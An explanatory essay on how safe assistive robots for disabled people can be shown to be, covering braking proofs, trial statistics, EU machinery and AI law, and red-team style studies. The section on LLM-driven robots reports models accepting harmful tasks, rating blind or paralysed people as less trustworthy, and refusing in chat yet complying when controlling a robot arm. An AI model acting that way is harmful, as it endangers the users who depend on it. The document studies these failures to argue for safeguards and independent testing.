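The obvious program slows the robot when its sensor measures a person less than a metre away. Verification would show that this is too late. If the robot moves at up to 1 metre a second, the person walks towards it at up to 1.5, and the sensor takes ten readings a second, the gap can shrink by 25 centimetres between readings. Slowing down takes time too. If the brakes can reduce the speed by 2 metres a second every second, the robot needs 0.4 seconds, during which it travels 24 centimetres and the person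 up to 60:

0.25 m + 0.24 m + 0.60 m = 1.09 m

The robot therefore has to start braking when the person is at least 2.09 metres away. If the engineers set the distance at 2.1 metres, the property holds in every situation the model allows.

The model does not allow for a person who runs. Someone running at 3 metres a second could be 26 centimetres away before the robot had slowed down. The proof also assumes that the brakes work, that the sensor detects everybody, and that nobody steps out from behind a door. Even if these assumptions hold, the robot could move at a safe speed and still bring its user the wrong medicine. Proofs are easiest for small parts with a clear job, such as the watchdog on the Washington feeding arm, and much harder for software that recognises people in pictures.

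### Why users may not trust a verified robot

In *The Trust-Safety Divide*, a 2025 position paper from the University of Southampton, Salehi Fathabadi argues that researchers who prove robots safe rarely work with researchers who study trust. Few people outside the field can read the proofs. In one example, engineers verify that an automatic train control system never causes a collision under specified track conditions. Operators who do not understand its decisions may still distrust and override it, which makes the trains less safe.

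This is plausible, but the example is hypothetical. The surveys the paper cites are about AI in business generally, so they provide little evidence of how people respond to verified robots. The operators may also have a point, since they might know about track conditions that the engineers left out of the model.

Salehi Fathabadi proposes verifying trust along with safety. Software would check whether each action is safe, predictable in its context and explainable to the particular user. These requirements are sensible, but Salehi Fathabadi also aims to identify behaviours that "reliably produce trust". That is a different goal, because a well-timed promise can produce trust in a robot that nobody has repaired.

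It would be more useful to tell users in plain words what a proof covers. An explanation of the speed-limit proof might read: "This robot slows down before it comes within a metre of anyone it detects walking towards it. It may not detect someone lying on the floor." A wheelchair user could check the first sentence by asking a friend to walk up to the robot, and would know from the second when to be careful.

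### What 300 trials can show

Trials use the real robot, including any sensor errors and worn brakes that the model left out. But they can only put an upper limit on how often it fails. Suppose a robot hands over 300 drinks without spilling any. If it spilled 1% of drinks on average, the probability of this would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. Testers can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. When there are no failures, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives roughly this upper limit.

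| Trials with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a year at that rate, with two uses a day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 69 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 7 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Fewer than 1 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 in about 14 years |

Seven errors a year may be acceptable in a robot that serves drinks, but not in one that gives out doses of a dangerous medicine. One user would need 41 years to complete 30,000 trials at two a day, so nobody can establish from their own experience that a robot's error rate is low enough for the medicine.

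The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and that the robot will work in similar conditions. Handing the same glass to the same engineer 300 times at noon is weak evidence of how the robot will hand soup to someone with a tremor in the evening. An update to the gripper's control software may mean starting the count again.

Testers should also decide in advance how many trials to run, and report all of them. A robot with a 1% failure rate has only a 5% chance of completing a batch of 300 trials without a failure. If its maker runs ten batches and publishes only the best, the chance of having a perfect batch to publish is about 40%.

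### What standards and product law require

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO 13482, its safety standard for personal care robots, in 2014 and has been preparing a replacement that covers service robots in general. According to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, the final draft was still in the approval phase in June 2026. Its requirements take account of physical contact between people and robots, but it excludes medical applications. A 2024 draft, listed in CEN's *Robotics*, also contained no requirements for carrying people or taking part in road traffic. If the final text keeps these exclusions, it will not cover the main dangers of a robot that carries its user across a road. ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

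The European Union's Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 is binding and applies from 20 January 2027. TÜV NORD's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* says there is no period in which makers can choose between the old and new rules. Machines that reach the market by 19 January must meet the old directive, so a robot that a shop sells from existing stock that March may not meet the new requirements.

| The Regulation requires | It leaves to the maker |
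|---|---|
| A risk assessment that includes foreseeable misuse | Estimating how likely and how severe each injury is |
| A machine whose behaviour can evolve to stay within a defined task and movement space | Defining that space |
| Such a machine, where relevant, to communicate what it will do and why in a comprehensible way | Choosing speech, lights or another channel |
| A warning if a fault in an unsupervised machine could endanger people | Choosing an appropriate sound or light |

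Some of these rules could help disabled users considerably. Makers must adapt the controls to the foreseeable characteristics of the people who operate the machine, and users must be able to test its safety functions where applicable. But under the Regulation, information and warnings on the machine should preferably be symbols or pictograms, which a blind person cannot read unless the symbols are tactile. The Regulation also excludes many domestic appliances, which come under separate rules for electrical and radio equipment, so regulators may have to decide whether a particular home robot counts as machinery.

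Many makers can assess their own products. The UK government memorandum in the Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026), written because the Regulation applies in Northern Ireland, explains that only products on a special list need outside testing. Makers can still assess some of those themselves if they follow a suitable harmonised standard, which is one the EU recognises as a way of meeting the law.

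The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI changed the AI Act in July 2026 so that the Act's high-risk requirements will not apply directly to machinery. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They include risk management, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. They will cover AI only if the machine is on the list for outside testing and the AI either performs a safety function or could endanger people by failing. The UK government expects few machines to qualify at present. Even software that fetches boxes could endanger someone by failing if the boxes contain medicines.

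The change means companies don't have to comply with two overlapping sets of rules, and EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes that the existing safety requirements still apply in full in the meantime. Ståhl and Romani (2026) criticise the delay in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*. They imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague and does not brake, leaving the driver with no record that could show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault.

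The Machinery Regulation only partly solves this problem. Machines whose behaviour evolves must allow data on their safety software's decisions to be recorded, and makers must keep the data for a year. But the data are only for showing national authorities, on request, that the machine complies. A blind person injured by a guide robot has no right under this provision to see what the robot recorded.

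Medical-device law applies when the maker intends a product for a medical purpose, which in the EU includes compensating for a disability. A powered wheelchair is therefore normally a medical device, while a humanoid robot sold for tidying is not, even if its owner cannot manage at home without it. EU law requires makers of medical devices to evaluate them clinically, monitor them after sale and report serious incidents. However, ordinary powered wheelchairs are generally in the lowest risk class, where makers usually declare compliance themselves.

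### When the robot will accept any request

Keeping a robot within a defined set of tasks is difficult if people can ask it for anything in ordinary language. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024; journal version 2025) asked four chatbots available in December 2023 to judge whether 31 harmful tasks were acceptable for a robot.

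| Chatbot | Harmful tasks accepted |
|---|---|
| HuggingChat (Llama 2) | 10 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 8 |
| Gemini | 3 |
| Copilot (GPT-4) | 1 |

The only harmful task that all four accepted was moving people's mobility aids into a corner without permission. Someone in bed whose wheelchair is across the room cannot get up without help. The request is easy to misjudge because moving a wheelchair is often reasonable, for example when its owner asks for more space, so a robot has to find out whether the owner agrees.

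The researchers also had an older GPT-3.5 model rate how much a robot should trust different people as collaborators. It assigned low trust to people described as blind, mute or paralysed. A robot that acted on such ratings might ignore a blind user's corrections.

The chatbots rated only written tasks, once each, and all of these chatbots are now out of date. Azeem and colleagues call a system unsafe if it accepts even one harmful task, much as one failed critical part can ground a new aircraft. They add that a perfect score would not prove a robot safe. Failing a system over one harmful task is a good rule for deciding what needs fixing, but it doesn't show how often a robot would cause harm.

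Newer models also fail such tests. Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, gave recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google five unsafe tasks. Seven models refused 73% of the requests in text. When six of them controlled a real two-armed robot by choosing where its grippers should go, they refused in only 18% of 612 trials. In the 254 trials that involved putting a can of compressed air on a burner or a power bank in water, they refused only 8 times. Claude Fable 5.1 read the labels on bleach and ammonia in 21 of 22 trials, but still tried to pour them together in 18.

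These results matter for people who cannot see, because someone who asks for "the can" on the burner may not know what is in it and would be relying on the robot to notice the mistake. The study used only one wording for each task, and one of the five tasks, stabbing a doll, would not injure anyone. It also did not repeat the mobility-aid request, so its results don't show whether newer models handle that better.

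In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) tested 72 models as planners for a simulated hospital robot. Their 270 harmful instructions included giving one patient medicine labelled for another. On average, the models violated medical ethics in 54.4% of cases. The median was 23.7% for proprietary models and 72.8% for models that anyone can download. The researchers turned off extended reasoning for almost all of the models, so some may perform better in actual use.

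A harmless instruction can also lead to a dangerous plan, so *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) evaluates the actions a model chooses. It reports safety awareness of 71% to 81% for three proprietary reasoning models and below 57% for the other groups of models. Even a model that recognises a hazard may fail to avoid it. *Look Before You Jump In* (2026) investigates this gap in 91 household scenes. Makers should therefore add safeguards that still work when the language model misjudges a request, such as a separate speed limit or a locked medicine drawer.

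### Who should do the testing?

If makers leave disabled people out of their tests, as half of the studies that Nanavati, Ranganeni and Cakmak reviewed did, even a perfect record may be weak evidence of how a robot will work for the people who depend on it. Disabled testers can add conditions the tests would otherwise lack, such as a tremor, a ventilator tube or a screen reader. They can also identify failures that engineers would count as successes, such as when a robot parks a wheelchair neatly beside the bed, but on the side where its owner cannot get into the chair.

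A few disabled testers cannot show that a robot rarely fails, though. Makers could run thousands of trials with dummies and staff first, then have a varied group of disabled people use the robot at home. This would also avoid exposing disabled people to faults that makers could have found with a dummy.

Incident reports can reveal faults that are too rare to show up in trials. Suppose 10,000 people each use the same model of robot twice a day, and a fault injures someone once in every 100,000 uses. A 300-trial test would have only a 0.3% chance of encountering the fault, but across all users the fault would cause about 73 injuries a year. If the victims or their carers reported a quarter of these injuries, the maker would hear of about 18.

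Reports are much less useful for mistakes that nobody notices. A person who cannot read labels will not report a wrong pill unless it makes them ill and somebody finds out why. So makers also need to check samples of the robot's work, for instance by having pharmacists inspect the dispensers it fills. They should publish the number of uses along with the number of incidents, because a popular robot can get more reports than a worse one that few people own.

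Independent testers have less reason than the maker to publish only the best results. According to The Robot Report, Azeem and colleagues call for independent safety certification like that in aviation or medicine in the journal version of their paper. In King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence*, Azeem says AI that directs robots around vulnerable people should meet standards at least as high as those for a new medical device or drug. Shared tools could make outside testing easier. *Inspect Robots* (2026) presents a framework that researchers used to measure how well several models did manipulation tasks and how often they refused unsafe ones, all on the same type of robot. Independent testers would still need to test major updates, and somebody would have to pay them without being able to influence the result.

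### Could certification itself create overtrust?

In the smoke experiment, the robot's lit-up sign made it seem legitimate to several people, and a safety certificate could have a similar effect. Suppose a robot successfully delivers 99% of cold drinks and 80% of hot ones, and its user expects 70% for both. A certificate based only on trials with cold drinks raises the user's expectation to 99% for both. The user is now right about cold drinks, but their estimate for hot ones has gone from 10 points too low to 19 points too high.

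The EU's CE mark carries a similar risk, because it often rests on the maker's own assessment. A buyer who takes it as proof of an outside test will trust the robot more than the evidence warrants.

This is a good argument against vague certificates, but it gives little reason to stop testing. Without certificates, users would still form expectations, probably from advertisements and other people's experiences. A certificate should state what the testers did and left out, in a form the user can hear or read: "Version 3 delivered 300 cold drinks to seated people without a spill. Nobody has tested it with hot drinks."

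Many users will forget the second sentence or never hear it, so the robot should enforce the limit itself, as the Machinery Regulation's requirement for a defined task space suggests. For example, a robot that won't carry hot drinks until someone has tested it on that task is less likely to burn a user who thinks the certificate covers everything.
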